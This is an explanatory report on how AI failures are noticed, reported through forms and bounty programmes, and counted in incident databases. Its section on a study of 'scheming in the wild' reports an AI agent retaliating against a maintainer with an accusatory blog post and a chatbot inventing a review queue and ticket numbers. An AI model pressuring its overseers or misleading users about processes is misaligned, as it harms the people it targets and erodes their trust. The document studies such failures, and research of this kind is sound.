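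Most people did very little. The median participant in every case posted once, and in the Twitter case only 5.9% of the 10,160 participants posted more than once. The accounts that posted most were rarely the ones whose posts travelled furthest. The researchers argue that short, angry or repetitive posts still matter, because together they attract journalists and put pressure on the company. Four prominent cases can't really test this, but Portrait AI fits the argument. It had the highest share of evidence and very little press coverage, and when the researchers wrote, its developer had done no more than add an apology and a promise of a fix to the app's description. (Many of the people who posted their portraits, though, were not trying to test anything.)

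The Apple Card case shows how hard it is for outsiders to prove a failure. David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, found that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He could make the comparison only because they were married. Other couples told similar stories, and New York's financial regulator investigated. It found no unlawful discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Some users and journalists rejected that conclusion, but they could not see the model or the data needed to settle the matter.

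In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched 23 people search Google Images for signs of bias, interviewing each for about an hour. They then asked the participants to keep a diary of harmful algorithmic behaviour for 14 days. Twenty-two people sent in 160 reports, 74 from their ordinary use of websites and apps and 86 from deliberate searching.

The participants' own lives strongly influenced where they looked and what they saw. The researchers had included a search for wedding pictures partly because the results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants also noticed the absence of disabled people. A group will probably miss harms outside its members' experience, which is a good reason to involve many kinds of users. Nobody who volunteered for this study described themselves as very conservative, and twice as many women as men took part.

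The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports. Participants sent in just over seven on average, so some of their work was unpaid. But people recruited and paid to look for bias will report more than people who come across it by chance. The reports also needed sorting, since only 77 of the 160 described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. In follow-up workshops, groups of three to five people each spent another 60 to 90 minutes discussing selected reports and writing fuller ones together, which the researchers found very valuable.

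### What companies can use

A company may have good reasons to want such reports and still not act on them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried to involve users in testing for harmful behaviour. Many wanted users to help find problems their own teams would miss. One, for example, worked on software for a language that nobody on the team spoke. Five wanted users' own words to persuade colleagues that a problem deserved attention, and one of the 12 said business owners responded far better to accounts of bad experiences than to numbers.

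The practitioners had trouble finding people with the relevant background, and guiding them without passing on the team's own assumptions. They also found it hard to combine the testers' answers, because if a product offends a small group, a majority vote may hide the harm the company was looking for. The practitioners also described fear of bad publicity, privacy and legal concerns, and commercial pressures that worked against protecting marginalised groups. Three of the 12 did this work on their own initiative because it was not part of their official role.

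The participants already believed in involving users. The researchers found recruitment difficult and thought practitioners might be wary of admitting flaws their companies had not made public. Companies with no interest in users' findings are probably missing from the sample, so the obstacles may be greater elsewhere.

Some researchers have built tools to make users' findings easier to act on. IndieLabel, a Stanford tool, helps people without technical training find biases in models that classify text and write reports for those who can change the models. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for image generators, which can show the results of two prompts side by side. Users fill in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed.

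Forty-five students used WeAudit for 40 minutes to test Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and the study produced 164 reports. If the students wrote all the reports in that session, each report took an average of about 11 minutes of a student's time. Most of the reports (74%) compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they noticed that the pictures of "Indian people" were much better in quality.

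The researchers then had 84 crowdworkers check the reports and showed the results to 10 industry practitioners, who considered them useful. Their praise in interviews is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reports led anyone to change a model. The study also suggests how much work people will do voluntarily. The students had three weeks to continue on the tool's discussion forum in their spare time, and 17 people left 62 comments.

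### What a screenshot can prove

Many users do none of this and simply post a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched such posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for signs of scheming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intended, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as open disobedience, that met only part of the definition.

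| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast, cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5. This score means that scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post accusing the person responsible of prejudice.

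To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The model's scores matched the experts' consensus at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts matched each other at 0.70. The model therefore applied the scoring rules about as consistently as a person would. But neither the model nor the experts could tell from a post what its author had left out.

A genuine screenshot can show that a behaviour occurred at least once outside a laboratory. This is useful because critics of scheming research have objected that its experiments are artificial. A shared link to the conversation is better evidence, since it shows more of the exchange and is much harder to fake. One of the reported cases concerns the reporting process itself. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, the company's encyclopedia, were in a review queue, and gave them ticket numbers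 and a waiting time of 48 to 72 hours. According to the researchers, no such queue existed, so the chatbot had misled a user about how the company worked, as in the Cursor case.

A screenshot is much weaker evidence of why something happened. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be working around a restriction, or it may have misread the instruction. Text that looks like a model's private reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its answer. Some of the cases include an "admission" after the user accused the system of lying, but a model that tends to agree with its user might make that admission even if it was false.

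A collection of screenshots also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversations went well, or how many went badly without anyone posting about them. A case enters the collection only if the user finds it striking, recognises it as unusual, has an account on X and is free to publish it. An employee who sees a coding agent misbehave on confidential work may have to keep quiet. Users of X are also more likely than most people to work in technology, so the sample probably overrepresents coding agents relative to consumer chatbots. The true number of cases is almost certainly higher than 698, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues say, but their data cannot show how much higher.

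The same problem affects the trend. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of flagged posts grew only 1.7-fold. The study does not establish that chatbots were "scheming" against users nearly five times as often as in October, although the news site Common Dreams reported this. More people may have been using agents, agents may have been doing longer tasks, or users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. The smaller rise in flagged posts makes a general increase in chatter an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between these other possibilities. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, also describes nearly 700 "real-world cases", although about three-quarters had only the lowest qualifying score.

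### Where to send a report

Someone who wants to do more than post on social media has to choose a recipient. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found five recurring problems:

- The systems are hard to find. Many researchers who look for flaws did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.
- It is often unclear what they accept. Google defines four kinds of attack through prompts, but its vulnerability programme covers only three of them.
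- The forms ask for different information and often omit details that engineers need, such as the model version and whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on to other affected companies.
- Few offer guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, where sending the evidence may itself be a crime.

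The amount of work also varies widely, as a selection of the forms shows.

| Where the report goes | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
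| MITRE ATLAS, a security project | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and the others may discourage people who fear trouble with an employer. Short forms are easier to complete but may not give the recipient enough detail to reproduce the fault. Filling in a dozen organisations' forms to report a flaw that several companies' models share could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

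Their proposed remedy is FLARE-AI, a common form they designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise it shows only the questions relevant to the case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can use up to 30.

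The larger aim of FLARE-AI is to send one report to everybody who needs it. The research paper describes automatic delivery to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. When the system launched on 1 July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it listed suitable recipients and produced a report for the finder to download and send. At launch, it therefore saved people more effort in writing a report than in delivering it. Zhu and colleagues were working with developers and databases to complete the connections.

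It is also uncertain whether a better form would bring in many more reports from the public. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. But they already knew what a useful report contains and had a professional interest in filing one. The team has not yet measured whether the system increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

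### What the finder receives

Someone who finds a failure may receive a reward, a promise of legal protection, or nothing. The reward is usually a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a fault. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. OpenAI and Anthropic, in the table above, both take reports through companies that run bounty programmes, but these two channels accept only vulnerabilities. A customer who gets a made-up answer about a refund has found a failure, and probably a flaw, but not the kind of security problem these programmes look for.

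A few companies have offered rewards for other kinds of faults. In 2021 Twitter published its image-cropping code and held what Li and colleagues call the industry's first bounty competition for algorithmic bias. Twitter's researchers acknowledged afterwards that no professional audit could foresee every problem. By then, thousands of users had exposed the algorithm's best-known fault without being offered a reward. OpenAI later ran a contest for feedback on bad ChatGPT outputs, but people continue to find failures after a contest ends. Anthropic reset usage limits after the Claude Code faults, but not specifically for the people who had reported them.

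Legal protection matters most to people who test systems deliberately. A researcher may have to break a safeguard to show that it fails, and doing so may violate the product's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do such work in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider these protections essential, and several of them had argued for safe harbours before designing the form. They also admit that a reporting system does not settle a researcher's liability. Someone who finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children is in a particularly difficult position, because a company's promise cannot make it legal to possess the evidence. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance for such cases.

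Ordinary users run less legal risk, but they also have less reason to report a failure. Reporting takes time, and most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have met the failure later. Users who can switch to another product may find that easier than filling in a form.

### An illustration of the reporting rate

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the share of affected people who report. The numbers are invented. Suppose a failure affects L people a day, a share r of them report it, the developer acts after k reports, and the fix takes d days. On average, k/r people must be affected before k of them have reported. Another L × d are affected while the developer works on the fix. The total is about

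k/r + L × d.

Suppose a failure affects 100 people a day, 1% of them report it, the developer needs 20 reports, and the fix then takes two days. The failure affects 2,000 people before the developer has enough reports and another 200 during the fix, for a total of 2,200. If 10% report it, the total falls to 400.

| Situation | Affected before the developer acts | Affected during the fix | Total | Days to gather 20 reports |
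|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 1% report | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 | 20 |
| General release, 10% report | 200 | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| Release to 1% of users, 1% report | 2,000 | 2 | 2,002 | 2,000 |

Better reports can help as much as more reports. If each report contained enough detail for the developer to act after five, the total at a 1% reporting rate would fall from 2,200 to 700. The real threshold is probably not fixed, because a developer has to distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, as Anthropic struggled to do in 2025 and 2026. The calculation also assumes that each failure affects a different person and that people report independently, but one widely shared social media post can prompt many others to report.

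The last row of the table shows a weakness of staged rollouts. Releasing the product to 1% of users reduces the number of people affected each day from 100 to one, but the developer still needs 2,000 affected people to get 20 reports, which would take about five and a half years. Most developers would widen the release much sooner if the first days brought no reports. In this example, though, a first week without reports would be very weak evidence that the failure is absent, because about seven people would have encountered it and there is a 93% chance that none of them would have reported it. To catch the failure at this stage, the developer would need a way to detect it that does not depend on complaints.

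## Incident databases and how an entry is made

Public incident databases exist so that companies can learn from each other's AI failures. A report sent to one developer may fix that developer's product, but another company may be about to make the same mistake. The founders of these databases borrowed the idea from commercial aviation, which archives and studies its accidents and near-accidents in shared databases. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Better safety systems and training also contributed, so the databases can't account for the whole fall.

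### Where AI departs from aviation

Aviation's records come largely from people with inside knowledge. Specialist teams investigate crashes and publish their findings. Pilots and other staff can also report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, so a near-collision can be recorded even if no newspaper covers it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the system combines several reports of one event into a single incident.

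AI incident databases rely mainly on news stories, and no agency investigates most of the events they list. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviews several critics who argue that these stories contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid the same fault. The paper contrasts them with the investigation of the first death of a pedestrian struck by an autonomous vehicle. Regulators published their reports on that crash, and a later study identified 24 separate sources of risk from the published accounts. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an AI investigation agency that would receive mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

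### The main databases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, and it opened to the public in November 2020. It held 962 incidents in March 2025. By mid-November 2026, the entries on its home page had reached number 1828. That slightly overstates the total, because editors retire the numbers of duplicate entries.

| Database | Run by | What it admits | Where entries come from | Who checks them | Size |
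|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Alleged harm and near harm involving AI; hazards separately, as "issues" | Public submissions and editors' searches, mostly of news | Human editors | Numbered to 1828, November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Independent researchers | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Public submissions and public sources | Human editors | 2,872 together with the AIID after merging, September 2026 |
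| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Incidents and hazards | News articles from a commercial feed | Software groups articles and writes summaries | 6,129 further incidents after screening and merging, September 2026 |
| AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Repository | Whatever the AIID admits | AIID reports | A language model classifies, with human spot-checks | Follows the AIID |

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. AIAAIC seems to add a good deal to the AIID, which can have supplied at most about 1,800 of the 2,872 incidents in the table's merged figure.

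The OECD's monitor is much larger because software collects the articles. The software groups articles about the same event into one entry and attaches a machine-written explanation of why the event qualifies. Entries can therefore rest on weak evidence. In one entry, the explanation describes an account of job losses as anonymous and unverified, but still classes it as an incident because the account describes harm that has happened. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

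The AI Vulnerability Database collects flaws instead of harmful events. Like the AIID, it took inspiration from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software security hole a standard identifier. Records of flaws look quite different from records of incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which used real cases to check a ranking of security risks, combined 6,297 records from general software vulnerability databases with 342 from AIAAIC. The vulnerability records are advisories and patch notes, while the AIAAIC records read like journalism. An engineer can often act on a patch note, but a news story is more likely to explain who was harmed.

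### One entry, from submission to classification

On 9 April 2026 the US law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case. The filing became Incident 1558 in the AIID. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the incident as a recurring example in its instructions to editors, so readers can follow how such an entry is made.

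Anyone can submit a public document, such as a news article or a court filing, by entering its address, title, author, date and full text in a web form. The editors call this document a report and keep its wording intact. They write the incident entry themselves as a separate record. Richards and colleagues found that most contributors had submitted one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors.

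An editor then asks five questions:

- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact product is unknown?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The motion counts as an incident because somebody filed it. False citations in a court document burden the court and the other parties, and under the guide a filing counts even if the lawyers later correct it. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, the editors would normally have treated them as a product error or an issue.

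Next, the editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. The editor would add a second newspaper's story about the motion, or a later penalty from the judge, to Incident 1558 as another report or as a response to it. In March 2025, each incident had between one and 58 reports attached.

The entry is dated the day of the filing, but editors added it to the database later, between May and July. In August, Atherton (2026) listed it in *AI Incident Roundup* under a title in which the firm "reportedly" filed the motion. By October, the model title in the guide no longer included that word and gave the name of the case. Editors may state an event plainly once the institution involved admits it or a court establishes it. Until then they keep words such as "allegedly", because they record public allegations without judging whether each one is true.

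Editors also tag the people, organisations and systems involved, usually pairing a specific name with a general class. "Sullivan & Cromwell LLP" goes with "Law firms", and the parties to this bankruptcy go with "Parties to legal proceedings". The general tags let a researcher find similar cases. If the sources do not name the AI tool, editors must not guess its developer, for instance from a list of the law firm's clients.

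The last step is to classify the incident. By 2024, human annotators had used two detailed schemes to classify 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents by type of harm and 188 by technical cause. MIT's tracker is an attempt to classify every incident. Under the current version of MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's language model rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

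The MIT AI Risk Repository tested its approach on only ten incidents, which two experts classified independently before settling their differences. The experts' initial agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their final labels at least as well as they had first agreed with each other. For severity that is a low standard, and the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents. They plan a larger study, with some incidents held back for checking.

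### The editors' hard choices

Few incidents are as easy to record as a court motion with a filing date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes harder cases, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm. The harm has no clear end date either, since some children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the scandal. Separate entries would better represent the harm to each family, but thousands of nearly identical records would swamp the rest of the database.

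For repeated failures, the editors devised the "variant", a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. They can use this category only if they know the causes. News reports about crashes involving one model of car often lack the technical details to distinguish a braking fault from a misread sign. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor advise linking the incidents as related and not calling either a variant.

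Disinformation campaigns also raise the problem of scale. The AIID has entries for long-running Russian operations and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The 2026 guide allows a campaign and one of its episodes to have separate entries if each is useful and well documented, and the same report may support both. Anyone adding up entries may therefore count some harm twice.

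Some harms appear only in the aggregate. One entry concerns research suggesting that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but they include such cases because the damage may be to society. Under the newer guide, a study that finds a statistical disparity without identifiable events counts as an issue until somebody can trace the incidents behind it.

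The boundary between an issue and an incident also depends on what prevented the harm. The editors record a near miss if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. This rule is sensible for a collection of failures, but it means developers learn little from the database about which safeguards work.

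Missing facts are harder to deal with than unclear definitions. Editors usually cannot see a system's logs or configuration, and sometimes nobody can, because the logs were incomplete or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. Their scheme for technical causes marks each cause as known or potential and keeps the passage and reasoning behind the label, so that a later reader can confirm or reject a potential cause.

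### How the rules change the count

The AIID's editors follow rules that make the number of entries a poor guide to the number of victims. When two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other in March 2026, the editors created two entries. They created only one for a Taiwanese romance scam whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and one for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

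Yearly totals also change because the AIID continues to add incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026, for example, includes Croatian scam videos from 2023 and 2024 that he found by searching Balkan news sources. Two people who downloaded the data a few weeks apart could therefore get different totals for 2025, which may be why one analysis of the AIID gives 346 incidents for that year and the Stanford AI Index 2026 gives 362.

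*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest careful count of incidents. The researchers needed a single list to compare with companies' financial filings, so they took records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in early September 2026. Because the monitor includes hazards, they first removed reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed. They then merged records of the same event and counted an ongoing episode, with any later lawsuits, as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 only from the monitor.

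Their work also shows that researchers may have to fill in missing data and reclassify entries. Of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings, 865 had no recorded date for the start of the harm, so they used the date in the database. They also reassigned the responsible parties, using the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, which is narrower than the AIID's. The AIID can list an attacker as a deployer, as it did with hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems.

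In October 2026 a German company opened ai-incidents.eu, a register with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the AIID and the OECD's monitor. The Austrian news outlet Heute points out in *Wenn KI versagt* that several records may describe the same event. Counting records can therefore give a total far higher than the number of incidents.

### What people have done with the entries

The AIID was intended for engineers. Researchers have used its entries to study software bugs and the monitoring of released models, but Richards and colleagues consider these lessons narrow because few entries have enough technical detail. The entries have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. Besides Incident 1558, at least seven other entries added between May and July 2026 concern AI errors in court cases. Some of those errors predate the entry for Incident 1558, and nobody knows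 how many more there would have been without the publicity.

Other users want an overview of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) includes AIID entries on generative AI in an index for insurers and treats the number of entries as a minimum. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. The AIID has also been used in teaching a machine-learning course, where it increased students' sense of urgency about AI harms.

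Richards and colleagues used the database to study what happens after a failure becomes public. They analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the March 2025 version, then examined the 48 incidents with reports that editors had tagged as responses. The AIID's editors began this tagging in 2023, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what went wrong and supply details missing from the news.

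Of 163 reports tagged as responses, 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which required a public, official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the incident. Many recorded what other people had done, and some contained only a quotation given to a journalist, often blaming a customer or supplier. Five were official and proactive, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. In these statements, the companies promised improvement but did not say what they had learned or would change.

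Incidents did not seem to draw more responses when the responsible organisation was known. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. In one such case, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated and the case contributed to a wider debate about new laws, although investigators had not recovered any images.

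The researchers also suggest that companies respond more seriously when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases. A missing tag is weak evidence that a company stayed silent, because somebody has to submit the company's statement and an editor has to tag it.

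The AIID has since broadened what counts as a response. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, any concrete action taken because of an incident now qualifies, including action by a regulator or a court. Many of the reports that Richards and colleagues excluded might qualify today, so a repeat of their study could find far more responses even if companies were no more forthcoming.

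## What incident databases miss and what their counts can show

Editors can apply their rules only to incidents that reach them, and most incidents probably never do. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The table shows how many of 6,400 hypothetical incidents would remain after each filter, assuming that half pass each one.

| Filter | What has to happen | Incidents left |
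|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm takes a form that somebody can notice | 3,200 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 1,600 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives | 800 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 400 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 200 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 100 |

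About 1.6% of the 6,400, or 100, become entries. The pass rate of one half is invented, and nobody knows the real rates. For fraud, one filter can be roughly estimated. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles consumer complaints.

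The entries would be a fair sample of incidents if every kind of harm had the same pass rate, even a low one. Suppose instead that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 30% chance. A thousand incidents of the first kind would produce about 531 entries, while a thousand of the second would produce fewer than one, so a threefold difference at each filter becomes a 729-fold difference in the database.

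### A viral chatbot and a quiet credit model

Two of the examples in Mengesha and colleagues show how unequal the chances of a failure reaching an incident database can be. In one, an American chatbot gives a user a shocking reply. The user notices at once and knows that a chatbot wrote it. The user posts a screenshot online, where it spreads. English-language journalists write about it, the company issues a statement, and someone submits an article to a database. If the reply caused harm or nearly did, the case falls within the database's scope.

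In the other example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks down people from certain postcodes. Like the job applicants in the hiring filter example, each person sees only their own refusal, and some may not know that a model was involved. The bank's data would reveal the pattern, but nobody has analysed it for that purpose. No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist takes up the story. Eventually the bank replaces the model, and the pattern is never identified.

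Even if a researcher later obtained the bank's data, the AIID's editors might record the disparity as an issue rather than an incident. The credit model could therefore harm far more people than the chatbot without adding to the incident count.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that harms that build up slowly also rarely appear in incident databases, because no single event sets them off. People have reasons to hide other failures. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work is unlikely to report its mistakes.

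Some people rely on others to report the harm they suffer. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. According to the study, emotional dependence on a chatbot, for instance, is probably undercounted because it seldom produces an event that anyone would report. The children might have described such harms differently, or mentioned others.

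### Who and what the databases overrepresent

Several researchers have measured how unevenly the databases cover countries, companies and kinds of harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined May 2024 data from the AIID and AIAAIC, the other large database with human editors. Allmendinger and colleagues provide newer figures from their merged list of 9,001 incidents.

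| Kind of skew | Finding | Dataset | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | US 46.9%, UK 6.5%, China 5.9%, India 2.3% | AIAAIC, 905 incidents, May 2024 | Agarwal and Nene |
| Sector | Media, entertainment, sport and arts 21.3%; automotive 9.5% | AIAAIC, 905 incidents, May 2024 | Agarwal and Nene |
| News source | Guardian 143 reports, Verge 95, New York Times 94 | AIID, May 2024 | Agarwal and Nene |
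| Submitter | Four named people submitted about half of the incidents | AIID, 657 incidents, May 2024 | Agarwal and Nene |
| Company | Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% | 1,901 incidents matched to US securities filings, September 2026 | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| Type of harm | Malicious use and misuse 43%; AI safety problems and failures 13% | Merged list of 9,001 incidents, September 2026 | Allmendinger and colleagues |

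These figures do not show how much is missing. The United States may have more incidents than most countries because it has many AI companies and many people using their products. AIAAIC's country field can also record where an incident originated rather than where it harmed people. Still, it is hard to believe that India, with over four times as many people, had only a twentieth as many incidents. Agarwal and Nene conclude that the databases underrepresent developing countries. They also suspect gaps in sectors such as telecoms and electricity, though incidents there may be rarer.

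Language probably explains part of the geographical skew. Richards and colleagues found that almost all of the AIID's reports came from English-language media, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover. A single editor's work, such as Atherton's search of Balkan news sources, can change the geographical distribution of reports.

The 76% figure covers only incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator. It excludes OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues linked to more incidents than any of those companies except Alphabet. In misuse cases, the company that made the tool may also go unnamed. Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that when a deepfake scam circulates on Facebook, the press names Meta but not the software behind the fake. More than a third of the AIID's incidents since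 2023 involved an unknown developer. The merged list identifies no company that provided or deployed the AI system for 1,706 of its 3,828 misuse incidents. Ranking companies by number of entries therefore partly measures how easily journalists can identify them.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University. That is an increase of 55%. Monthly incidents in the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 in January 2026. Neither figure shows by itself that AI systems became more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

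recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded.

Suppose that in one year the number of conversations with a chatbot triples, the harm per conversation falls by half, and the share of harms that reach a database doubles. The database will show three times as many incidents (3 × ½ × 2), although total harm has grown by only 50%.

All three quantities are probably changing at once. Atherton told Booth that recorded incidents have risen partly because the media scrutinize AI more closely. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and suggests that underreporting is by far the stronger effect. If so, the databases could understate the growth in harm. No one has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

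The apparent trend in AI incidents depends on the measure. In a survey in the same Stanford HAI report, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the AIID's count rose by more than half. But among the organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers harms that organisations know about in their own operations, so it would miss most of the scams and deepfakes in the AIID.

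Driverless cars provide a clearer example because US law requires specified companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of the distance its cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues give 537 reported crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly involving property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated, partly from milestones announced by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

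### A method for estimating the trend

Nobody collects figures this good for most AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working with weaker evidence, borrowing from epidemiology, where researchers also have to deal with incomplete reports and unknown numbers of people exposed.

An analyst starts by writing a question that specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For driverless cars, the question is how many crashes causing injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. "Are driverless cars getting safer?" would leave too many choices open, such as whether to include cars that need a human driver's attention.

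The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash filings. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources and, if those are inadequate, asks experts for a plausible range. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum, since the true harm can't be lower than the recorded harm.

If experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues regard abstaining as a finding because it stops people from treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

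When both trends are clear enough, they place the question in one of four categories.

| | Harm per unit of exposure is falling | Harm per unit of exposure is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure is falling | Receding | Concentrating |

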